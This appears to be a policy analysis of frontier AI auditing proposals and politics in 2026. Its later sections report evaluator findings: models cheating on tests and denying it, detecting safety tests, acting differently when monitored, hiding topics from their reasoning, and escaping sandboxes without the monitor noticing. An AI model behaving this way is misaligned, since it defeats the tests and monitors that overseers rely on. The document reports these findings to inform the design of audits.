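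### When would the tests become compulsory?

The duty Hassabis proposes would begin when the protocol "is shown to be effective and robust". He didn't specify who would have to be convinced, what evidence would be enough or how long the trial could last. Bengio told Fortune that he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily, but that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system.

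The supervising agency would be a better judge of the protocol than the standards body, with the body supplying the evidence and outside scientists checking it. The body would have the experts and the data, but it would be assessing its own work, and its funders would have a financial interest in the result. Some funders might want the voluntary phase to last, while others might want a duty that their competitors would find hard to meet.

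Accounting offers a partial precedent. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, recounts how the accounting profession set up an international standards committee in 1973, which remained "a club" for a quarter of a century. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001, 28 years after the committee was set up, the standard-setters became independent of the industry that paid for them. A public regulator had decided when the private body was good enough, an arrangement missing from Hassabis's essay.

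Measuring whether a protocol is effective is hard because nobody has a list of which real models are dangerous. Researchers could instead train some models to have a hidden dangerous ability, mix them with harmless ones and count how many the protocol flags. Catching all of ten such models would be weak evidence, because a protocol that catches only 74% of them would still catch all ten about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the protocol catches at least 95% of them, researchers would need to plant 59 and have it catch all 59. They would also have to count false alarms, because a protocol that flags every model would catch all the dangerous ones.

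The voluntary phase would itself provide poor evidence, because developers with something to hide could stay out and the body would mostly learn how its tests perform on models from cooperative companies that had helped write the tests. This is a good reason to introduce held-out tests before testing becomes mandatory, but Hassabis promised them only "eventually" and did not say which would come first.

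If the tests are revised quarterly, critics could also always say that the current version is unproven, because a protocol validated in March would be out of use by December. The supervisor could avoid this by approving the process for writing and checking tests rather than each test. It would also help to set a date, such as two years after the body opens, when the duty begins unless the supervisor publishes evidence that the tests are not ready.

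Hassabis's condition is even vaguer than the one in OpenAI's blueprint, which would require evaluations only once CAISI has enough capacity. That capacity can at least be judged from CAISI's budget and staff numbers.

He wrote in his essay that formalisation "could quickly follow", which also seems optimistic given the law. Kahn writes that no federal agency except the SEC has a clear basis in law for handing powers to self-regulatory bodies. That goes too far, because the federal energy regulator supervises the electricity body on Google's list. But Congress passed a law first for both the SEC and the energy regulator. A president could probably set up voluntary testing by executive order, but a general ban on selling models that fail a private body's tests would probably need an act of Congress.

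### What happened in Washington

The White House had already recommended in March 2026 that Congress support industry-led standards and not create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI," according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). A private body was therefore an easier request than a public agency.

Moving from voluntary to compulsory testing was harder. In May Trump abandoned a draft order on voluntary review of frontier models just before he was due to sign it. According to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, his adviser David Sacks had begun to worry the night before that the review might one day become mandatory, even though the draft expressly stated that it created no licensing requirement. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, concluded that this administration would go no further than voluntary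 measures. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that the order Trump signed in June did not compel companies to share information about their latest models.

Hassabis openly proposed what Sacks had feared, but his essay was well received. Kahn reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea, that Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and that Sacks thought it had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. Some of this support may have been only for the voluntary first stage, and Altman and Musk did not commit to the second stage by calling the idea thoughtful.

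By then the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar plan inside the government. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, describes an independent regulator that would answer to the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan in July, and Trump had not yet seen it. The report's sources hoped the plan would satisfy both banks worried about cyberattacks and AI companies tired of improvised restrictions. They could not say what tests the regulator would run or who would fund it.

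The proposal got as far as a draft executive order. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials circulated a text calling for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but work on it then stopped. On 28 August, *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) also described the plan as stalled. Meanwhile, the White House finished the voluntary testing framework that the June order had called for, but kept it private. Forlini (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would see it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September.

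In mid-September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis took this as a warning about any federal supervisor. He argues that since a Supreme Court decision in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, and by then the Treasury's version had the new body reporting to a Treasury official whom the president could dismiss. He instead proposes that a board independent of both industry and government set standards, and that auditors check companies against them. His concern applies equally to FARO, since Google would give the agency supervising it an "ultimate veto".

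The administration chose a lighter arrangement. On 29 September it announced the accord under which companies promised to hire external auditors. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord resembles the first stage of Google's proposal, an outside check on a company's internal controls, but it has no FARO to write standards or receive the reports, and no equivalent of Hassabis's test of the model.

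Oversight then moved closer to the president. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", which also includes Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Bessent's seat gives the idea of a self-regulatory body at least one sponsor on the task force. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Hassabis had told Axios that he wanted the body running "before year-end", but by early December there was no public sign that the White House had revived the draft order.

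## Meta's case against mandatory outside review

Meta is the only one of the four companies that has not proposed making outside scrutiny a legal requirement. In August 2026, while the White House was considering a testing body like the one Hassabis wanted, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, raised concerns about it with President Trump. That summer he had published two long arguments against concentrating control over AI. They are stronger objections to giving a body the power to block models than to audits.

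### Earlier objections in California and Europe

In June 2024 Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, wrote to Senator Wiener to oppose SB 1047. He argued that the bill would discourage open-weight releases by holding developers responsible for what others did with their models. He also objected that it relied on safety standards that did not exist and that it would add to a patchwork of state rules.

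The point about standards applies to the bill's annual audit, but less than it seems to, because a compliance audit can check whether a company followed its own written safety protocol.

In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would not sign the EU's Code of Practice. He said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The commitment to use outside evaluators does go beyond the Act, but Kaplan did not single it out, so the refusal is only weak evidence of what Meta thought about evaluators. The Act's duties still apply to Meta, as they do to companies that signed the Code.

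### Meta and the voluntary American reviews

There were two arrangements for the government's voluntary reviews. Putting the events in order resolves most of the apparent conflict between reports from the summer of 2026 on whether Meta had joined.

The first was CAISI's set of testing agreements with individual developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the new agreements of 5 May, which left Meta as the only major American developer without one.

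Later that month, Zuckerberg helped to stop an executive order Trump was about to sign. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks all called Trump. The order would have created a voluntary scheme for companies to give their models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported it. Zuckerberg may have shared Sacks's fear that the scheme would become compulsory.

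On 23 June *The New York Times* reported that officials had been pressing Meta by email to accept reviews. Meta replied that it was working through the details and said, "We hope to sign the agreement soon", according to a Reuters report in the *Deccan Chronicle*.

The second arrangement was the framework that Trump's June order had called for, which officials finished around 1 August. Semafor reported on 4 August that Meta, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had not yet seen the details. Meta went to the White House briefing that day, Forlini reported. An article on the AI Now Institute's website then listed Meta among the companies "taking part in the process".

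Meta was not party to the CAISI agreements in June, but it attended a briefing on the new framework in August. Attending a briefing doesn't commit a company to hand over a model, and none of these reports describes a signed agreement. Zuckerberg signed the White House accord on 29 September, but that commits Meta to hire an external auditor, which is separate from government testing.

### Zuckerberg's argument

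Zuckerberg set out his views on 28 July 2026 in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, and at much greater length on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Both are about who should control superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Neither discusses third-party audits, so the case against compulsory testing has to be inferred from their arguments about control.

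Zuckerberg argues that because people want different things, no AI system can serve everyone's values at once, so a single superintelligence, or a small group controlling one, would have to favour some people over others. He therefore wants safety to come from a balance of power. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others were discussing.

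On this view, a test that can block a release is dangerous because the developer still has the model. If the best cybersecurity model in the world failed the test, the public couldn't use it, but the company that built it might still be able to. Zuckerberg considers this outcome, where leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves, the worst case.

Who writes the tests also matters. Google's plan would put industry representatives on the standards body's board, and Hassabis would have the body consult developers on its first tests. If most of those developers sell access to closed models, they may favour tests that suit such models. This concern follows easily from Zuckerberg's warning against proposals that centralise superintelligence, though he did not raise it about any particular testing body.

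He then argues that wide access helps defenders. More people can find and fix flaws in open software, and he notes that Hugging Face relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during its recent security incident. Governments and large companies will also have more computing power than most criminals, so they can get more out of the same model.

His last argument concerns China. He argues that competitors copy innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable, and a policy that delayed American releases by a month "could add significant risk to American leadership". He accepts that taking more time over new risks may lead to safer solutions when the American lead is longer, but he objects to a fixed review period for every model.

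This is a serious case against giving one body a veto over releases, but a much weaker one against the other kinds of audit. An annual check on whether Meta followed its safety framework would not delay a release or take a model away from anyone. A published review of its risk report would spread information that only the company has now. And if the worst danger is a laboratory secretly keeping a powerful model, someone outside the laboratory has to be able to find out, which the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could do. Zuckerberg's argument therefore supports more outside scrutiny of internal models, even if it also supports less control over public ones.

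The claim that defenders can match attackers if both have the same tools depends heavily on the type of attack. Two opposing lawyers with the same tools are evenly matched. In cybersecurity, a bank with the same model as the attacker can look for the same flaws, but it needs time to fix them, and a hospital with old equipment may need much longer. Zuckerberg accepts that critical systems need a head start.

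The argument is weakest for biology, because owning a copy of the model doesn't protect anyone from a pathogen. Zuckerberg is also less confident here. In the July article he wanted more coordination between governments and other institutions on releasing capable models responsibly. In the August essay he pointed out that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have. He proposed tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of treatments, and said the strategy should change if harmful examples began to emerge. Waiting for such examples is reasonable when a risk starts small, but the first engineered pandemic could kill a very large number of people.

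### Checkpoints and the board

Zuckerberg proposes two safeguards of his own. Under the first, frontier developers would lend the government technical staff and give it intermediate training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. The government could then use the unfinished model to find and patch weaknesses in critical systems before the finished one is released to the public.

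Giving the government checkpoints is in one respect better than a test shortly before release, because officials would learn about a new ability while the developer could still change the training. But it is not a third-party audit. Zuckerberg says the checkpoints are for government "use and review", but he sets no standard for the review, doesn't require findings to be reported, and specifies no consequence if they are bad. The government would also be partly a customer, using the model to improve its own security.

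A checkpoint can also differ a lot from the product. Later training may teach the model to use tools or work on its own for longer, and developers often add safeguards late, so a clean result in March might not hold for the model released in June. CAISI could turn the arrangement into proper outside testing by running a fixed set of tests on the checkpoints, repeating them on the final model and reporting the results.

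The second safeguard is internal review by Meta's board of directors, which Zuckerberg calls independent. The board will approve the company's safety criteria for new models and check each release against them. Zuckerberg wrote that nobody, including himself, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. He encouraged other companies to adopt similar structures and thought an industry-wide version would also help.

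The board's second task resembles a compliance audit, but directors are part of the company they would be checking. They owe duties to its shareholders and would depend on its staff for most of their information. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he has great influence over who the directors are. The essay includes no promise to publish their findings and does not specify whether they would review a model before or after its release.

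The board could still be useful. Directors who had approved a rule against releasing a model with a certain ability would find it awkward to ignore a breach, and they could ask for evidence that an outsider might never know existed. Under the September accord, Meta's external auditor is to report to a board committee. If the auditor tests what management tells the directors, the board and auditor together would be a much stronger check than the board alone. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026) describes a safety framework and the company's Safety & Preparedness Reports, so an auditor would already have documents to start from.

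### The call to Trump and the ratings alternative

Zuckerberg spoke to Trump in the week of 17 August about the plan for a regulator modelled on FINRA, according to a Politico report described in The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*.

Politico's two sources differed on what Zuckerberg wanted. A senior White House official said he opposed the proposal. Another person familiar with the call said that Trump had initiated it and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to change his position. According to this person, Zuckerberg said any appointees should share the president's light-touch approach. Meta declined to comment.

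Both accounts could be true, since someone who dislikes a plan may also try to soften it. The second account raises doubts about the regulator, because if the White House chose reviewers who favoured light rules for that reason, the body could stop very little. A company would also have influenced who judges its models, which is the danger that closed-model companies pose in the argument above.

The order that Trump dropped in May was already voluntary, so the call doesn't quite fit the pattern The Next Web sees, in which binding reviews become voluntary after industry objects. But the call showed that Zuckerberg could take his concerns straight to the president, which very few critics of Meta can do.

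The White House was also considering a weaker alternative from Sacks, who had called the regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He preferred a body like the Motion Picture Association, which runs the voluntary US film ratings system. On his podcast, he argued that the association's standards had prevented more intrusive government action and said Musk supported the idea.

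A ratings body could do real outside testing, with good evaluators who examine models in depth and publish what they find. Cloud companies or insurers might then refuse to deal with unrated models, much as many cinemas avoid unrated films. But a film rating mostly helps parents decide what their own children watch, whereas the people most at risk from a dangerous AI model may never use it. A criminal looking for help with a cyberattack might prefer a model with a bad rating. Ratings would therefore be better at helping companies choose a reliable product than at preventing catastrophes, unless the law attached consequences to them.

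### Open-weight models

On the day of the August essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that can run on a personal computer. It also promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, a more powerful model. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg called for the United States to lower barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones.

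Users can strip the safeguards from published weights, and nobody can recall the copies. Live in the Future's *The Government Will Test Every Major AI Model Before Release* puts downloads of Llama, Meta's older open-weight family, at more than 1 billion. That figure overstates the number of users, since one developer may download a model many times, but it still suggests that a recall would be hopeless.

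This is a strong argument for testing before release. Suppose testers discover, 30 days after a model's release, that it gives serious help with biological weapons. The developer of a closed model can block that use on day 30. If the weights are public, the developer can warn people but can't recall the model. If the ability then stays dangerous for three years, the exposure lasts about 36 times as long as it would with the closed model.

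The same facts also make a requirement to pass an audit much harsher on open-weight developers. A sensible tester would have to test an open model without its safeguards, while a closed model with the same abilities could pass with its safeguards on. A false alarm might force the open developer to retrain the model or abandon its release. And if a foreign lab had already published an equally capable model, blocking Meta's would protect almost nobody. Zuckerberg thinks restricting access to foreign open models would not be effective either.

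A fair test would measure how much danger a release adds beyond that of the models people can already download. Muse Glimmer would probably pass it quickly. The baseline should stay fixed, though, or a series of models could each add a little danger and still pass.

Delay is less of a problem when a company offers a hosted version of a model before it publishes the weights. Meta launched Muse Spark in April and promised the weights of a later version in August. Testers could use such a gap to examine the model with its safeguards removed while customers use the hosted version. This wouldn't help a small developer with no hosted service, but most proposals exempt small developers.

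Open weights let any researcher examine a model without the company's permission, which is a clear advantage for auditing. But this scrutiny comes after release, and researchers can't learn from it how the company decided to release the model or what more powerful models it has kept internal.

Meta may not keep publishing the weights of its most capable models. In October it announced Muse Wonder, which it said matched ChatGPT and Claude. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, notes that the company had not said whether it would publish the weights, a decision that affects how it must file the model in Europe. If Meta keeps them closed, the special difficulties of open weights will not be a reason for it to avoid a test of its strongest model.

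### What critics replied

Several critics doubted that spreading superintelligence would keep it under control. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a pause in advanced AI development. He noted that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. A balance of power among people assumes that each person controls their own AI. Zuckerberg replies in the essay that billions of people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so wide adoption would mean that alignment with users had been solved. But people can trust a system that behaves well in ordinary use and fails in the rare, dangerous situations that a good tester looks for.

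Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg about the value of open models for defence, but objected that if everyone used Meta's models, only Meta would benefit, even if the models were fully open. That is a fair reply to the argument about concentration, since a billion people whose agents come from one company don't act as independent checks on each other.

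Kevin Frazier, who broadly likes Zuckerberg's vision, made the criticism most relevant to audits. *Manifesto Destiny* (Frazier, 2026) compares the new promises with two older ones. In 2009 Facebook began letting users vote on some of its policies, but it later ended the votes. In 2020 it launched the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its decisions about what people may post, because Zuckerberg had concluded that the company should not make so many important decisions alone. Frazier thinks the board has largely fallen short of expectations.

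The comparison is imperfect because reviewing individual posts differs from approving a model's release, but it makes the new arrangement look weaker. The Oversight Board's members come from outside Meta and publish their decisions, and it still disappointed. The directors who will review model releases are insiders with no stated duty to publish. Meta could also change the directors' powers, as it did with the user votes, whereas it would need Congress to repeal a legal audit requirement.

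Meta's choices matter more now that it has caught up with its rivals. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues that a coordinated effort to slow AI development will fail if one party refuses to comply, and calls Zuckerberg an accelerationist. Voluntary audits depend a little less on everyone taking part, because an audit of Anthropic is still informative if Meta declines one. But a company with an unaudited rival has less reason to accept a slow or embarrassing audit, and Meta's slowness to join the voluntary reviews is one of the better arguments for making them mandatory.

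## What outside auditors can and cannot do today

Each of the four companies has argued at some point that AI auditing was too immature for some kind of legal duty. "Immature" can mean at least five different things:

- Too few organisations can do the work. Anthropic told the NTIA in 2023 that people with the necessary skills worked almost exclusively at AI companies, and the European Code excuses a company that can't find adequate experts.
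- There are no agreed standards. OpenAI asked in its 2023 comment what standard an auditor should hold a company to. Meta objected to SB 1047 partly on this ground, and Google's Kent Walker raised the problem again in 2026.
- The tests are unreliable. Anthropic warned the NTIA that evaluation was less mature than outsiders assumed.
- Auditors see too little. This complaint comes mainly from evaluators, such as the METR employee who considered companies' reluctance to share information a bigger obstacle than METR's lack of staff.
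- Auditors may not be secure. Anthropic told the NTIA that giving auditors a model's weights would create a serious risk of theft.

Companies could fix the access problem themselves, so it is a poor reason for them to oppose a mandate. The other four need separate answers.

*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) presents the conclusions of the NTIA, which received more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 from individuals. Goodman agreed that robust evaluation was "still an emerging field" and that audit standards needed much more work, but she did not conclude that the government should wait. She recommended guidelines for audits and auditors, public support for datasets, computing power and training, and compulsory independent evaluation of high-risk AI "as needed", which for some models would take place both before release and regularly afterwards. She also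 encouraged policymakers to consider each recommendation separately, so a requirement would not have to wait for the guidelines.

The NTIA report covered many kinds of AI, including systems that threaten people's rights, so it gives only general support for auditing frontier models. ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) quotes an objection from Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, who wanted American businesses to hire more developers and engineers, not more auditors and lawyers. She thought voluntary frameworks would adapt better. Her argument would apply just as well if auditors had excellent tests.

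### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) gives the most detailed account of what auditors can do. Its 48 authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, two evaluators that could gain work from more auditing. That is a reason to be a little wary of their optimism, but they are frank about the field's weaknesses.

The paper defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The definition requires that the auditor have deep, secure access to non-public information, so testing a public chatbot is not an audit. The paper says frontier AI auditing "does not yet exist", although it counts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest level it defines.

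They want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one model can be misleading. Suppose an auditor confirms that a public model refuses to help with cyberattacks. The company may still use a stronger model internally with fewer safeguards, loosen the public model's filters a week later, or store its weights where someone could steal them.

Few audits could rule out all of these problems, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain, and the dates for the three higher levels depend on investment.

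| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Also some model internals, samples of training logs, decision records and staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
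| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system or decision, including model weights and training data | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, computing hardware and facilities at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities, spends a limited time attacking the safeguards, reads what the company provides and interviews a few key staff. After three weeks, it might report that it found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. It would notice an obvious contradiction between the company's policy and its documents, but it would take most of the company's statements on trust. It could also miss an ability that takes unusual skill to draw out.

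At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, checks that the model it examined is the one customers use, and looks for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by a model). It also reads release checklists and interviews staff to see whether decisions follow the written policy. This can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes that the parts it sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving it.

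At AAL-3, several accredited auditors, funded by someone other than the company, are allowed to examine anything and to follow major training runs and releases as they happen. They could catch most concealment, but a determined company could still tamper with the monitoring equipment, so a very sceptical observer might not rely on them when the stakes were extremely high.

AAL-4 should withstand even that. Independently chosen teams would inspect hardware and buildings with little or no warning, and employees could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing. Intended uses include verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

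The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the leading few. In January only AAL-1 was achievable. The paper's date for AAL-2 has now passed, and embedded evaluators of the kind Anthropic has started to work with could probably carry out much of an AAL-2 audit if they can read decision records and repeat the company's tests. The dates for the top two levels look optimistic, since the paper called AAL-4 infeasible when it was written.

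Cost is a weak reason to delay mandatory audits. Anthropic's proposed law would start to apply to developers that spend $1 billion a year on AI, and a $1 million audit would be about 0.1% of that spending. Finding qualified people is harder than paying for the audit.

### Are there enough evaluators?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI in January 2026. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. CAISI had substantially less. Among smaller organisations, SecureBio works on biological risks, Transluce studies how models work internally, and Gray Swan, FAR.AI and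 Haize Labs try to break safeguards.

This small field can do a fair amount of work. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in the two years to December 2025, though studying one risk takes much less effort than auditing a company.

Whether there are enough evaluators depends on what a law requires. Suppose it required two reviews a year of each of five developers, and each review took ten people three months. That would be 25 person-years of work, or about a third to 70% of METR's and Apollo's combined staff on the January figures. The two could do it only by dropping much of their other work, so other organisations would have to take a share. Examining every major model thoroughly before release would require more people, often at short notice and sometimes for several companies at once.

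The paper similarly concludes that evaluators could not meet demand if every developer wanted an audit at the highest levels, but could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels by recruiting from related fields. The shortage of evaluators is therefore a better argument against immediately requiring deep audits of every developer than against requiring any audits at all.

Specialisation makes the shortage worse than the headcount suggests. An expert on pathogens can't easily replace an expert on deceptive models, and a full audit needs both, as well as someone who understands how companies make decisions. The paper suggests that a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole result. This is sensible, but one busy specialist could then delay several audits.

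### What companies let evaluators see

Most evaluators get the same access as an ordinary customer. Companies rarely share a model more than a few weeks before launch, and evaluators often have only days to work. Up to January 2026, evaluators rarely if ever received training data, the model's internals or even basic documents on how the company trained it.

In the most in-depth pilots that Brundage and colleagues knew of, evaluators got the model's written reasoning, versions of the model trained to help with any request, some internal documents, one staff interview and the company's private assurances on particular points. Evaluators can learn very little from one interview about how a company with thousands of employees decides to release a model.

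Access has varied a lot from model to model:

- For Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. It saw evaluation results, descriptions of safeguards and information about how people were using the models.
- For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used private statements from the company about its expectations for later models, so that its risk analysis could look ahead.
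- For gpt-oss, an open-weight model, OpenAI let outsiders criticise drafts of its risk assessment, which dealt with attempts to make the model more dangerous by fine-tuning.
- For Claude Mythos 5.2, AISI tested a version before release with the safeguards turned off, according to a December 2026 report by ifeng, a Chinese news site.

These arrangements have produced some useful results. AISI and CAISI found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. METR had seen the full version of one company's safety document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable, which readers of the public version could not have judged.

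According to the paper, there were no known outside assessments of a frontier company's safety culture. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, which makes it hard to find out how much those testers saw. Meta, Mistral and xAI have worked with outside evaluators less consistently than Anthropic and OpenAI.

Even testers who have formally been granted good access run into practical problems. A company may limit how many questions they can send, update the model halfway through the test, or switch without notice to a weaker version when its servers are busy. If the model changes, a careful evaluator can get accurate results for a model that differs from the one customers use.

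Companies can also withdraw access. Anthropic reportedly declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British institute, yet AISI's December findings include a pre-release Claude model. Testing that depends on a company's goodwill may not cover the release that matters most. Evaluators also have a reason to phrase bad news gently, because they will want access to the next model.

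### Standards for evaluators and for companies

Evaluators have made more progress on how to report an audit than on what a company must do to pass one. In December 2025 METR, SecureBio, Transluce and others founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard covers who carried out an assessment, what they examined, what limits the company put on their access and what they were free to publish. The disclosure laws in California and New York lack this kind of detail.

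There is no comparable agreement on how much danger is too much. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Evaluators assume different attackers and score the model's answers differently, so a model could pass with one and fail with another even if neither made a mistake.

In October, AISI acknowledged in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to oversee frontier systems. It planned to work with companies to develop best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and said it was not seeking to impose requirements. A law passed now would therefore have to either let a regulator set the standards later or rely on the standards companies set themselves.

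Companies' own standards are often too vague for an auditor to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. It found that their safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, "genuinely independent audits" and clear rules on who decides.

The index credited Anthropic for a comparatively detailed framework with commitments to third-party audits, and OpenAI for strong external testing. It recommended that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit and that Meta create auditing mechanisms for its framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment and Meta a D+, though this grade covers companies' own tests as well as outside ones.

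The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, but seven outside experts did the grading. A bigger limitation is that they worked from public documents and companies' survey answers, so the index is better evidence of what companies have promised than of how good any audit was. The index also predates the September accord, in which all four companies promised to hire external auditors.

### Why a clean test result is weak evidence

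Auditors usually learn more when a model fails a safety test than when it passes. If a tester gets a model to produce a working cyberattack, that shows the model is capable of it, but if the attempt fails, the model may lack the ability or the tester may have lacked time, skill or the right tools.

The time testers have can affect what they find, as AISI's work on jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safety rules) shows. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, says that the time AISI's experts needed to find a general jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about 40 times as long. The safeguards had improved, but the experts could still get past those of every system they tested. A tester who gave up after an hour would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was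 secure.

Models can also spoil a test by cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. A model that finds the answer key may look more skilled than it is, so the tester has to check how it got each answer as well as whether the answer was right. AISI built an automated monitor to catch cheating and compared its results with examples people had found by hand. It still treated the monitor's count as a minimum, because the monitor could miss cases.

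Auditors face a harder problem when a model can recognise a test, because it may then behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Suppose a model takes a dangerous shortcut in 10% of ordinary tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well whenever it does. Testers would see the shortcut in only 1% of tests. Running ten times as many tests would not correct the error, and would make testers more confident in the 1% figure.

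*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that in a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never detecting tests to detecting them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the researchers as Neo Research and notes that the finding raises doubts about whether such tests are valid. A model that detects a test won't necessarily behave differently, but the tester then has to show that the detection didn't affect its behaviour.

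Neo Research could catch DeepSeek's model because the model wrote down its suspicion. AISI's December findings suggest that testers will be less able to count on models doing this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than expected.

One of those properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. ifeng reports that, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a particular subject out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. This result doesn't show how often models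 hide things unprompted, but it means a tester who finds no mention of a test in the model's reasoning can no longer safely conclude that the model took the situation as real.

AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The newest model in the study, which AISI identified only by a code name, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

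The researchers had told the models to escape, so this experiment measured their ability to do so. ifeng reports that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them. This finding is the closest to test recognition, and it is a problem for any audit that relies on watching a model for a few weeks.

Testers can respond by making tests look more like real work, comparing the model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use, or studying its internal activity. Each of these needs deeper access than most evaluators get, so limited access makes unreliable tests harder to fix. *Loss of Oversight*, a May paper by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government and elsewhere to describe how auditing models before release could become harder.

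### Are the evaluators themselves secure?

An evaluator has to protect the company's secrets and keep a dangerous model under control. The companies have mostly worried about secrecy, but AISI's experience in 2026 raises more doubts about control.

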